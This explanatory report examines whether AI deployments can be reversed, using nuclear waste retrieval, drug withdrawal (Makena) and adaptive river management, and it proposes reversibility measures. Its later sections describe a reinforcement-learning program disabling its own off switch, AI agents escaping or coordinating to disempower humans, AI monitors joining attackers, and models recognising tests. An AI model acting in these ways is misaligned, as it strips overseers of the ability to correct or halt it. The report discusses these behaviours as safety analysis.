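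In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project accepts that officials will have to make disputed judgements because no one can measure these risks well, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. AI policy researcher Helen Toner worries that officials will have to rush a review tied to a release. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. An agency that had examined a model in April would be better prepared to judge a report of a fault in June.

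## Reversibility in nuclear waste, drug approval and ecosystem management

AI developers, customers and governments are still arguing about who may withdraw a model and on what evidence. People who bury nuclear waste, approve drugs and manage rivers have faced similar questions for decades. They have tried, with mixed results, some of the rules that AI legislators are now proposing.

### Nuclear waste and the retrievability scale

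Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Most countries with a long-term plan for it intend to bury it deep in stable rock, which should contain it without anyone's help. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) spent four years studying how far later generations should be able to change their minds. Its *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) distinguishes two abilities that people often confuse. Reversibility is the ability to go back on a decision, for example by cancelling the next set of tunnels. Retrievability is the ability to bring buried waste back to the surface. For an AI developer, halting a rollout differs from recalling copies of a model in a similar way.

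The NEA's retrievability scale follows a container of waste through six stages.

| Stage | Where the waste is | What retrieval would involve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In storage, before disposal | Moving the container |
| 2 | In an open underground cell | Reversing the steps that put it there |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Breaking the seal first |
| 4 | In a sealed zone with filled access tunnels | Digging out the tunnels |
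| 5 | In a closed repository | Digging down from the surface again |
| 6 | In a closed repository, in the distant future | Mining waste whose container may have decayed |

At each stage retrieval gets harder and more expensive, while the site depends less on people to keep it safe. Countries that require retrievability try only to avoid making retrieval needlessly hard, for example by using longer-lasting containers or a filling that is easier to dig out. These precautions cost money, and retrieval itself would be a separate expense. Retrieving all the waste in a repository would generally require a new licence, a safe place to put it, and money that nobody raises until the decision to retrieve is made.

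An operator also can't use retrievability to make up for a weak safety case. While part of a repository is open, the operator may rely on being able to remove a container to correct a mistake. Once that part is closed, it has to be safe even if nobody ever retrieves a container.

### Cigéo and its hundred years

France has written reversibility into law. Its radioactive waste agency, Andra, wants to build a repository called Cigéo about 500 metres down in a layer of clay near Bure, a village in eastern France. Amblard and Salmon (2026) assessed the plan for the French parliament in *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*. Cigéo would take 83,000 cubic metres of waste and cost €37 billion, up from an official figure of €25 billion in 2016. The first waste would arrive around 2050, and the first high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, around 2080.

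The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, quotes the law in full in its *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023). For at least 100 years, successive generations must be able to continue the project, or to reconsider it and manage the waste differently. Andra must build in stages and review reversibility at least every five years. It must start with a pilot phase in which every container stays easy to remove and staff practise removing some. The government must then submit a bill on the conditions for reversibility to parliament before full operation can begin, and only another statute can authorise final closure.

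Environmental groups challenged the law because it guarantees nothing to people living after the hundred years end. The court upheld it, citing these safeguards and the legislators' wish not to leave the whole burden of the waste to future generations.

Some waste may also be retrievable for less than a hundred years, because Andra's *Un projet de stockage profond flexible et réversible* counts the period from the arrival of the first container. If that happens in 2050 and the site closes a century later, the high-level waste that arrives in 2080 will have been retrievable for only 70 years.

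Keeping nuclear waste retrievable is a hard engineering problem. The clay slowly squeezes the disposal cells, which must hold their shape for more than a century. Containers of high-level waste will lie end to end in narrow tubes over 100 metres long, and robots may have to clean off rust before pulling them out. According to Bure en Retz's *EXTRAIT RAPPORT COMMISSION SURETE NUCLEAIRE*, a French parliamentary inquiry doubted that retrieval would be possible after the first few decades. The environmental federation France Nature Environnement went further and called it technically unthinkable.

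Nobody can yet say who is right, because Cigéo contains no waste. In August 2026 a public inquiry supported the project but asked for closer parliamentary control of the pilot phase and for reviews devoted to reversibility, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). The government has not yet decided.

Reversible storage failed at an older French site, Stocamine, which held toxic chemical waste in a former potash mine in Alsace. It opened in 1999 with a permit that described the storage as reversible, and a fire ended deliveries in 2002. Workers later removed a little over 2,000 of the 44,000 tonnes, but retrieval was slow, dangerous and expensive. The tunnels were closing in around the rest, and the state chose to seal it in. Cigéo's compulsory retrieval tests are a sensible response to this kind of failure, though a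 test on new containers in new tunnels can't show how either will behave after 80 years.

### The objection to staying open

A nuclear waste repository is safest after closure, so keeping it open so that waste can be retrieved delays that safety. Until it closes, it needs ventilation, maintenance and guards. At Cigéo, radiation will break down the material in some containers and release hydrogen, which could explode if fans didn't carry it away. About 18% of the inventory is waste mixed with bitumen, which can burn as long as there is oxygen in the tunnels. Amblard and Salmon regard the operating period as the critical phase of the project, whereas most of the public worries about the distant future.

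An open repository also needs somebody to look after it. Andra has agreed to study what would happen if a war or a collapse of institutions led people to abandon the site halfway through. Retrieving the waste is dangerous too, because it exposes workers to radiation and they may drop or damage a container.

Suppose a nuclear waste repository has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious fire each year it stays open, or about 1% over a century. If a hidden flaw in the repository would do as much damage as the fire, keeping it open for the century is worthwhile only if there is more than a 1% chance that people will find such a flaw in that time and prevent the damage by retrieving the waste. The figures are invented, and neither risk is easy to estimate, but the example shows why CoRWM, the British government's advisory committee on radioactive waste, wants disposal to proceed as soon as practicable,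 at a pace that keeps the public's confidence.

That confidence is the best argument for retrievability. If people refuse to accept an irreversible repository, the waste stays in surface stores, which need looking after indefinitely. A hundred years of retrievability may be worth some extra risk underground if the alternative is no repository.

### How drug regulators release a medicine early

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. Phase 1 tests its safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tries it on up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The number of people grows with each phase, as in a staged AI rollout, but a phase 3 trial also has a control group, which shows what would have happened without the drug.

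These trials can take a decade, and patients with a serious illness may die waiting. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval. The company shows that its drug affects something reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as the size of a tumour, and the FDA lets it sell the drug while a confirmatory trial tests whether patients do better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw its approval. Patients get good drugs sooner, but some take drugs that don't work, which they and their insurers still pay for.

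Approving drugs on early data depends on the FDA being able to withdraw them later. Companies have usually withdrawn their drugs themselves once the agency made clear that it intended to act. According to Fortune (2023), Makena was the first drug approved on early data that the FDA had to force off the market. In 2011 the agency revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer against the maker's wishes, but the drug stayed on sale for other cancers.

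### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, 36% of those who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The FDA accepted this as a likely sign that babies would be healthier and gave Makena accelerated approval.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
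| March 2019 | The company announces that the confirmatory trial has failed |
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing |
| October 2022 | After a three-day hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during another trial |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

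The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, included 1,708 women. About 11% gave birth before 35 weeks whether or not they received Makena, and the drug did not make their babies healthier. It could also cause blood clots and depression, so FDA staff saw no reason to keep it on the market.

The hormone's wide use had slowed the trial, which began in 2009 and took nine years to recruit enough women. American doctors already considered the hormone standard care, and few women wanted to risk getting a placebo. More than 60% of the participants came from Russia and Ukraine, and under a quarter from the United States. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, because widespread adoption of the product made it harder to test whether it worked.

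It also gave Makena's defenders an argument. Almost 60% of the women in the first trial were Black, compared with about 7% in PROLONG, and the women in PROLONG were at much lower risk of a premature birth. Covis, which by then owned Makena, and maternal health campaign groups said that the drug might still help those at highest risk. BioPharma Boardroom's *Covis Statement on FDA Decision to Withdraw Approval of Makena®* (2023) includes the company's reminder that Makena had been the only approved treatment. The difference between the populations was a fair point and a reason to run another trial, but it wasn't evidence that the drug worked. FDA staff looked for a group of women who had benefited in PROLONG and didn't find one.

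Makena stayed on sale throughout the dispute. The procedure would have been slow even without the campaign. After the 2022 hearing, the presiding official wrote a report, and according to the FDA, both sides had until March 6, 2023, to respond. Covis then offered to withdraw the drug gradually so that women could finish their courses, but the FDA (2023) ended approval of Makena and eight generic versions with immediate effect. According to Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, the decision came two and a half years after the proposal.

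### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, while the Makena case was still open. Under the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months. The FDA also no longer needs to hold a formal hearing, which took two years to arrange for Makena, before it withdraws a drug. The company is instead entitled to an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, a written appeal and a period for public comment.

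The shorter procedure could have saved much of the two and a half years. The rule about starting trials early would have made no difference, because PROLONG was already recruiting when the FDA approved Makena. A trial that has started can still stall once patients can get the drug without joining it. The FDA would have done better to require that recruitment in the United States be nearly complete before approving Makena, although that would have delayed a drug that looked very effective in 2011.

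### Adaptive management of ecosystems

Managers of rivers, forests and fisheries often have to act before they understand the ecosystem. The ecologist C. S. Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed adaptive management for such cases in the 1970s and 1980s. Managers treat each policy as an experiment. They write down what they expect, carry out the plan, monitor the results and revise the policy. *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, by Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, describes the same cycle of intervention, evaluation and adjustment.

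In passive adaptive management, managers choose the policy that looks best and change it if the results disappoint them. In the active form, they try different policies to learn which is best. For example, they might set a high fishing quota in some lakes and a low one in similar lakes nearby. They learn more this way, but in some places they have to use a policy they expect to be worse.

Since 1963 Glen Canyon Dam has trapped most of the sand that the Colorado River used to carry into the Grand Canyon, so the canyon's sandbars, where young fish shelter and rafters camp, have been washing away. In the spring of 1996 the US Department of the Interior released about 1,270 cubic metres of water a second for a week to imitate a natural flood. Scientists expected the water to lift sand from the riverbed and leave it on the banks. New sandbars did form, but much of their sand came from older sandbars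 upstream, and the new ones soon began to erode.

The department therefore timed later floods to follow storms that washed in fresh sand from a tributary. In 2012 it adopted a protocol that allows a flood whenever enough sand has arrived, and it ran five floods over the next six years. The floods rebuilt many sandbars, but these erode within months and need another flood. Each flood sends water around the turbines, so electricity customers lose some cheap power. After the 2023 flood, damage was also found in the dam's bypass pipes.

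The programme has worked as a way of learning, because the 1996 experiment proved an assumption wrong and managers changed what they did. It has only partly worked as a way of undoing the dam's effects. Managers can easily stop a flood, but the sand it carries downstream doesn't come back. Agreeing on conditions for acting also doesn't guarantee action. In autumn 2021 there was enough sand for a flood, but the department cancelled it because the reservoir was so low.

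Few programmes get this far. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 articles on the subject, of which only 61 claimed to put the method into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published any monitoring data. Even the 13 varied greatly in whether they compared alternatives or kept monitoring. Some managers may have done the work without publishing it, so the true number is probably higher. But Walters saw a similar pattern first-hand in the 25 planning exercises he had taken part in by 1997, which led to seven large experiments, only two of them well designed. He blamed institutions more than science, because agencies avoid experiments that might embarrass them and cut the money for monitoring.

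### Which lessons carry over to AI

The three fields differ from AI, and from each other, in ways that affect how much a developer can borrow from them.

| | Nuclear waste | Drugs | Ecosystems | Hosted AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Seasons to decades | Weeks to months |
| Who decides | Agency, regulator and parliament | Maker and regulator | Often dozens of agencies and interest groups | Developer, sometimes a government |
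| Tracing the product | Operator records each container's position | Makers number each batch | Water, sand and animals move freely | Easy for weights, hard for outputs |
| Who pays if a reversal comes late | Future generations and waste producers | Patients and insurers | Wildlife and people who live off the land | Users and bystanders |

The rule about closed repositories applies almost unchanged to AI models. A developer that hosts its model can rely partly on being able to withdraw it, as a repository operator can rely on being able to retrieve waste while the tunnel is open. Publishing the weights is like permanently closing the repository, so the developer should first show that the model is safe even if it can never be withdrawn.

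Cigéo's retrieval tests are also worth copying. Before a new model's general release, a developer could withdraw it from 1% of its customers for a day to find out which of them have a working fallback. The customers would need to agree in advance, perhaps in exchange for a lower price. Rehearsing a withdrawal is much cheaper than digging up a container, so developers have less excuse for skipping it.

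Makena shows why developers should set up a comparison before everyone wants the product. If an AI developer with 10 million users keeps a random 1% of them on the previous model, its control group will have 100,000 people, almost 60 times as many as took part in PROLONG. The developer can then see whether the new model makes people more dependent or worse at their jobs, which user complaints wouldn't reveal. Users in the control group may object to getting the older model, but they lose less than a patient who receives a placebo.

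Legislators could also learn from the four years that Makena stayed on sale after its trial failed. They have to decide whether people may keep using a product while its maker disputes the evidence. There was a case for continued use of Makena because no other approved treatment existed. An AI model usually has a substitute, often its previous version, which strengthens the case for emergency orders that take effect before court review.

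The record of adaptive management suggests that it is easy to promise to monitor and revise a plan and then neglect to do so. An AI developer can guard against this by setting aside money for the work before release and having someone outside the product team publish the results. The developer has one advantage over a river manager, which is that it can collect most of its data automatically.

These timetables don't carry over to AI. A review every five years suits a repository that will operate for a century, but a developer may replace an AI model several times in a year, which would also make a nine-year trial useless. Makena was the same compound in 2019 as in 2011, so PROLONG's results applied to every dose, but a study of an AI model may be out of date as soon as the developer updates it.

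An AI developer cannot foresee each loss of reversibility the way nuclear waste engineers can. Waste gets harder to retrieve when workers fill a tunnel, which they do on a known date and after a formal decision. A model gets harder to withdraw when a bank connects another program to it or a user starts confiding in it, and the developer may not learn of either.

Downloaded model weights also differ from nuclear waste and drugs because they can be copied and never run out. A container of waste is in one place. Makena's doses were scattered, and the FDA's drug centre acknowledged that a limited supply had already been distributed when approval ended, but doctors would use up those doses or the doses would expire.

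## Measuring reversibility before release

AI developers don't seem to have an accepted equivalent of the six-stage scale that engineers at nuclear waste repositories can use to describe how retrievable a container is. Researchers have proposed several measures, but each covers only part of what makes a deployment reversible.

Some proposals score single actions, as Waghmare and Sufi do with their five classes. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) does this numerically for AI that repairs failing computer systems. Each type of repair has a reversibility score *r*, such as 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration, 0.30 for redirecting traffic and 0.10 for a restart. The software then calculates its confidence that it could undo a particular repair:

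*RC* = 1 - (*B* / *B*max) × (1 - *r*)

*B* is how much of the system the repair could affect, and *B*max is the largest *B* among the repairs being evaluated. The software makes a repair without a person's approval if *RC* is at least 0.6. Oddly, this means that whether a repair needs approval can depend on the other options. If redirecting traffic is the only option, it scores 0.30 and needs approval. If the software is also evaluating a repair that would affect twice as much of the system, the same redirection scores 0.65 and needs no approval, although it is no easier to undo.

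Other proposals check for documentation. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines an off-switch as a set of documented procedures for limiting access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. A developer should have all of these, but documenting a procedure doesn't show how long it takes or whether it works.

Han and Boyle's "revocability frontier", so far only a proposal, comes closer to measuring a whole deployment. It is the lowest risk a supervisor can achieve at each level of useful service.

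Engineers, banks and regulators already use most of the quantities that a fuller assessment needs. The set below combines them for AI deployments. This combination is new and untested.

### The time to undo a deployment

The first measure is the time from the start of the harm until people have put right what they can:

time to undo = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt + time to restore

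This total is useful only in comparison with the time until the harm becomes permanent. Suppose the online retailer's agent misleads ten customers a day about faulty goods, and each customer throws the goods away after a week. If the retailer finds the fault, stops the agent and contacts everyone affected within five days, nobody will have thrown their goods away. Each day beyond the first week adds ten customers who have, which makes 230 after 30 days and about 1,430 after five months.

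Developers should publish all four parts of the total, because each needs a different remedy. The retailer took five months to notice the fault but could revoke the agent's key in minutes, so a faster off switch would have saved almost no time. But in OpenAI's September 2026 incident, most of the delay came after the alarm, so the 35-second halt OpenAI has since introduced would have shortened it a lot, provided somebody gave the order promptly.

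Outages are relatively easy to detect. On July 9, 2025, a faulty code change disrupted one of OpenAI's models for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35, until the company rolled the change back. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) explains that the change went to a cluster of machines that mainly handled low-priority work but was also running some live services. Customers can watch for such failures themselves. Salesforce's *Detecting OpenAI AI Provider Issues in Under 10 Minutes* describes the dashboard that replaced the software company's manual checks of each AI supplier's status.

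A dashboard that tracks outages won't necessarily reveal wrong answers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model whose decisions get worse as a lender attracts a new kind of customer. The model answers every application on time, so the usual checks detect no fault. To measure detection time for this kind of fault, the lender has to test the model regularly on cases with known answers.

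### How long a service can be down and how much work it can lose

Reliability engineers set two targets for recovering from a failure. The recovery-time objective is the longest acceptable interruption to a service. The recovery-point objective is the largest acceptable loss of recent data, expressed as a period of time. If the retailer copies its order database at midnight each day and the database fails at six in the evening, the retailer loses 18 hours of orders. To meet a recovery-point objective of one hour, it must copy the database at least hourly.

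These targets need care when an AI agent has been making mistakes unnoticed. If the agent has written false summaries into customer records since January, last night's backup contains them too, and the latest clean copy is five months old however often the retailer makes backups. So the retailer needs a log of the agent's changes as well as backups.

British financial regulators use a similar target called an impact tolerance, the most disruption to an important service that a company can accept. Shelby recommends that companies extend it to cover accuracy. A bank might decide that its payment screening has failed if it misses more than 5% of a test set of invented frauds, even if the software never stops running.

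Researchers working on AI agents have been slow to adopt such measures. *Always-On Agents* looked at 27 works on agent memory that included some form of rollback and found none that reported how often recovery succeeded, how much it lost or what resources it used.

### Four more measures

A fast reversal may still be incomplete or too expensive, so the set includes four other measures. The examples use the bank and the retailer, with invented figures.

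| Measure | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of a halt | Share of running copies that stop | 97%, if three of 100 copies run on a customer's isolated network |
| Fallback capacity | Share of essential work the fallback can carry | 70%, if 28 analysts can check 1,400 of the bank's 2,000 alerts |
| Withdrawal cost | Everyone's losses | $16 million, if the bank loses $6 million and its customers $10 million |
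| Traceability | Share of outputs with a record of the exact model | 80%, if labels identify 240 of the 300 commits that a model wrote |

Traceability can look better than it is because the true number of outputs is often unknown, as with code that AI agents commit without leaving a trace. Shu and Wei argue that people's ability to trace an action to a human decision falls towards zero as AI makes more decisions. Their proof assumes that the additional decisions dilute responsibility, so it isn't independent evidence that they do, but it is still a good reason to measure traceability again as use grows.

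A developer should set a minimum for each measure and delay the release if any of them falls short. Averaging the measures into one score would be a mistake, because excellent labels don't make up for a halt that reaches no copies of the system.

### Three withdrawals compared

The table applies the measures to the withdrawals of Fable 5, Claude at the Pentagon and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

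| Measure | Fable 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | About two days after release | Not applicable, since the dispute was over contract terms | 14 months, for the abuse images in the training data |
| Time to decide | About a day | Unknown | Eight months until the publisher removed its page |
| Time to halt | Same day, under five hours after the written order | About seven months, by official accounts | Immediate for the official page, never for saved copies |
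| Time to restore | 19 days until the model returned | Overlapped with the removal | An afternoon or so for users to find another copy |
| Time until harm became permanent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reach of the halt | All public access, as far as is known | About 90% by September 10, and later all, though this is disputed | The official page only, with an unknown number of copies left |
| Fallback capacity | Unknown, though older Claude models were available | Unknown, though rival models were available | Nearly all, because identical copies were available |
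| Withdrawal cost | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, probably small |
| Traceability | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Many entries are unknown because nobody has published the figures, even for withdrawals that attracted a lot of attention. The time it took to halt Fable 5 is public partly because a programmer happened to be running a script that evening.

Fable 5 took 19 days to return, but many customers could use an older Claude model the same evening. A developer should therefore report both how long the original model was unavailable and how long customers had no working substitute. Pentagon staff kept using Claude while they moved to other models, so the time to halt and the time to restore overlap. Total elapsed time is the better figure there, because adding the two would count some months twice.

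### Relative reachability

A more formal measure comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted programs to finish a task without causing needless damage. They compared the situations, or states, that are still reachable after an action with those reachable from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the program had done nothing. The penalty for ending up in state *s* instead of the baseline *s*′ is

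*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) - *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the program can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the program is already in *x* and falls towards 0 as *x* takes longer to reach.

Suppose the retailer has only three possible arrangements, and each month needed to reach an arrangement multiplies *R* by 0.9. Adding or removing the agent takes a month. Letting the staff go also takes a month, but rebuilding the team takes six. The baseline is to keep using only staff.

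| Arrangement to reach | From staff only | From staff and agent | From agent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Staff and agent | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Agent only | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The last penalty is the average of 0.52, 0.37 and 0. The third term is 0 because the formula assigns 0 to any arrangement that has become easier to reach. By this measure, letting the staff go loses about nine times as much flexibility as running the agent alongside them.

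Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in simple grid games. In one, the program could take a short route that pushed a box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or a longer route that left the box movable. With the relative reachability penalty, the program took the longer route. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the program could return to the baseline, failed because it treated every irreversible change as equally bad.

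The choice of baseline matters too. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline in another game, the program took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they used inaction as the baseline, it left the sushi alone. But in a third game, some versions of the program that used the inaction baseline disabled their own off switch. They were penalised only for losing options, and a program that is still running probably has more options than one that has been switched off. For an AI deployment, the options to measure are those of the people responsible for the model.

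Nobody can calculate relative reachability for a society. The exact method compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond simple grids. Describing a society with only 100 yes-or-no facts gives about 10³⁰ possible states. The method also needs a simulator to predict what would have happened without the AI. It gives every state equal weight, so losing a trivial arrangement counts as much as losing a hospital's ability to work by hand.

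The researchers suggest using a representative set of states and weighting the important ones more heavily. A developer could similarly list a dozen arrangements people might want back, such as a bank screening payments without AI, and estimate how long each would take to restore. Customers and the public should help choose the arrangements and their weights, because these are judgements about what matters.

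### Drills and planned outages

Recovery tools can fail when people need them, which is a good reason to test them rather than rely on estimates. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) graded 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of AI agent software in real work.

| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| Full recovery | 19 |
| Partial recovery | 54 |
| Failure | 45 |
| Unclear | 10 |

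Only one of the 15 rollbacks fully succeeded. One user's "undo" command removed the agent's bad edit but also the user's own unsaved work. Another user's command reversed the main agent's changes but not those of its helper agents. Most of these accounts come from pages where people report software problems, so the true success rate is probably much higher. But the projects seldom publish their own measurements, so outsiders have little other evidence.

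A withdrawal drill can measure all four parts of the time to undo. Before release, a developer could plant a harmless fault, such as a wrong opening time for an invented shop, in a version used by staff and pilot customers. The developer would then record when somebody notices, when the person on duty decides to act, when the last copy stops and when the fallback is working. Afterwards, staff would try to find every reply that contained the wrong time, to measure traceability.

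In a rollback drill, staff should restore the earlier version using only what the developer has stored for an emergency. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what this might include: the old configuration, the versions of connected tools, the settings that route requests and any steps for converting stored data. If staff have to ask a former colleague for a missing setting, the developer can add it to the stored material while that is still easy.

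Drills are better at finding faults than at proving there are none. Ten successful drills in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 to bring that limit down to 5%. A developer can revoke a test account's key every day, but it will only ever carry out a few full withdrawals.

The average recovery time can also hide the worst failures if it includes only successful recoveries. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent software that recovers in about 10 milliseconds from single failures its programmers anticipated. When failures combine in ways they didn't anticipate, the software never recovers and finishes the task with steps missing.

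After release, planned outages can test customers who would never volunteer for a drill. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes one such practice at Google. An internal service, Chubby, was so reliable that other teams built software that couldn't work without it. Google began shutting Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when real failures hadn't used up its permitted downtime, which exposed those teams' mistakes early. An AI developer that promises 99.9% availability could do the same for up to about two hours a quarter. It should exempt emergency services and others whose users could be hurt, and test their fallbacks separately.

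Planned outages may also preserve the skills they test. In a mathematical model by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures leave people 2.7 times as capable. No experiment has confirmed this figure, but analysts who regularly screen payments without AI will at least get some practice.

Developers and customers need to repeat the measurements because dependence grows after release. A developer might measure again each time the number of users doubles, or about ten times between 1,000 users and a million. A bank should also measure again whenever it connects another program or cuts staff. Long gaps between measurements are risky if skills can collapse suddenly. At the steepest point in Park and colleagues' model, an increase of 0.01 in the AI's capability reduces human capability by about 0.12.

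### When a good score is misleading

If a bank announces a drill a month ahead, managers can cancel holidays, update the manual and bring back former analysts for the day. The drill then measures what the bank can do with a month's notice, which it won't have in an emergency. Someone outside the team should choose the date and tell only the few people who need to know to keep the drill safe. Comparing announced and unannounced drills would show how much of the score comes from preparation.

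A company can also score well on reversibility by shifting losses to other people. If a bank freezes every payment when its model fails, it halts the system quickly and prevents fraud, but its customers miss rent payments. OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o was quick, but the company's accounts wouldn't have included the distress it caused. An estimate of the losses from withdrawing a system should therefore list who bears each one.

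Changing a definition can also improve a score without improving anything else. The bank could raise its fallback capacity from 70% to 100% by deciding that small payments aren't essential. Han and Boyle recommend defining the prohibited effect before a test, so that nobody can make a design look safe by narrowing the definition afterwards. Essential work should be defined before the test for the same reason.

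The hardest problem with measuring reversibility before release is that nobody depends on the model yet. A developer can test in advance whether its halt reaches every copy and whether its labels work, but not how many companies will dismiss staff or how many users will confide in the model. The ease of withdrawing a model during a pilot is therefore a best case. Shelby describes a company whose customer service assistant is easy to replace as long as the company keeps its staffed contact centre. If managers later cut those staff, the fallback becomes "fictional", and the old score is wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

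## Whether reversible deployment protects against catastrophe

People were still in control when OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update and when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. A far more capable AI system might fail in a way that leaves nobody able to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) must therefore succeed on the "first critical try". He allows that researchers might solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thinks they won't have them.

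### The space-probe comparison

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to launching a space probe that no technician can reach afterwards. NASA's engineers could still correct problems on Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, by sending it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This cut off the radio link they needed to correct the mistake, and they never regained contact.

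An off switch for AI can fail in the same way. OpenAI's Control Room is partly protected against this because jobs stop if it breaks down. But a copy of the model on someone else's server doesn't check with Control Room.

Yudkowsky's other space example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

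A project can also have only one try even if its parts have many. France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, using what it had learned in the First World War. In May 1940, German troops came through a gap in the fortifications at the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders had thought possible. French soldiers could lose a skirmish and fight again the next day, but it was too late for France to extend the line. Similarly, a developer that has rolled back a hundred faulty updates still gets only one try at preventing a failure that would end its ability to roll anything back.

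### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the claim more precise in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, the ability of AI systems to kill or disempower all humans if they try. The first critical try comes when AI systems first gain this ability. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do, because nobody could stop them. Developers may not know when that point arrives, and if they pass it safely, a more powerful system may bring another critical try.

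| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent without help from other agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | A group of agents that can act together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and block their ways of coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Agents that seek power separately within a short period | Blocking coordination isn't enough, so this is harder |
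| Long-term correlation | Agents that seek power separately over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever has such an advantage, but he expects that a group of agents eventually will have one if AI development continues unabated. People will probably need AI agents to defend against other AI agents, and the defenders could join the attackers.

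Being able to withdraw models helps most with long-term correlation. If one agent escapes in January and an unrelated one in July, people have six months to contain the first and fix the weakness it exploited. Withdrawal helps least when AIs coordinate and the AI monitors that are supposed to raise the alarm are among them.

### How much people can learn from failures that aren't final

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) rejects the idea that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Carlsmith gives the example of catching an AI system in a failed attempt to take over. He also points out that a critical try is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could be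 poisoned, but that is very unlikely. People have also succeeded at hard things on the first try, such as landing on the moon, after learning enough from similar but less dangerous work.

Sam Marks, another safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that each new level of AI capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce that probability. Researchers can study how the weaker systems go wrong, use them to do more safety research and strengthen society's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble their successors.

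Yudkowsky replies that he never denied people could learn from earlier systems. NASA learned a great deal before it launched the Mars Observer, and still lost it. He argues that every survivable AI experiment uses a system that can't kill everyone, and a system that reasons well will recognise that it can't. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could already recognise nearly all conventional tests as tests. This supports the premise that models can tell tests from real use, but doesn't show that they will behave worse in real use.

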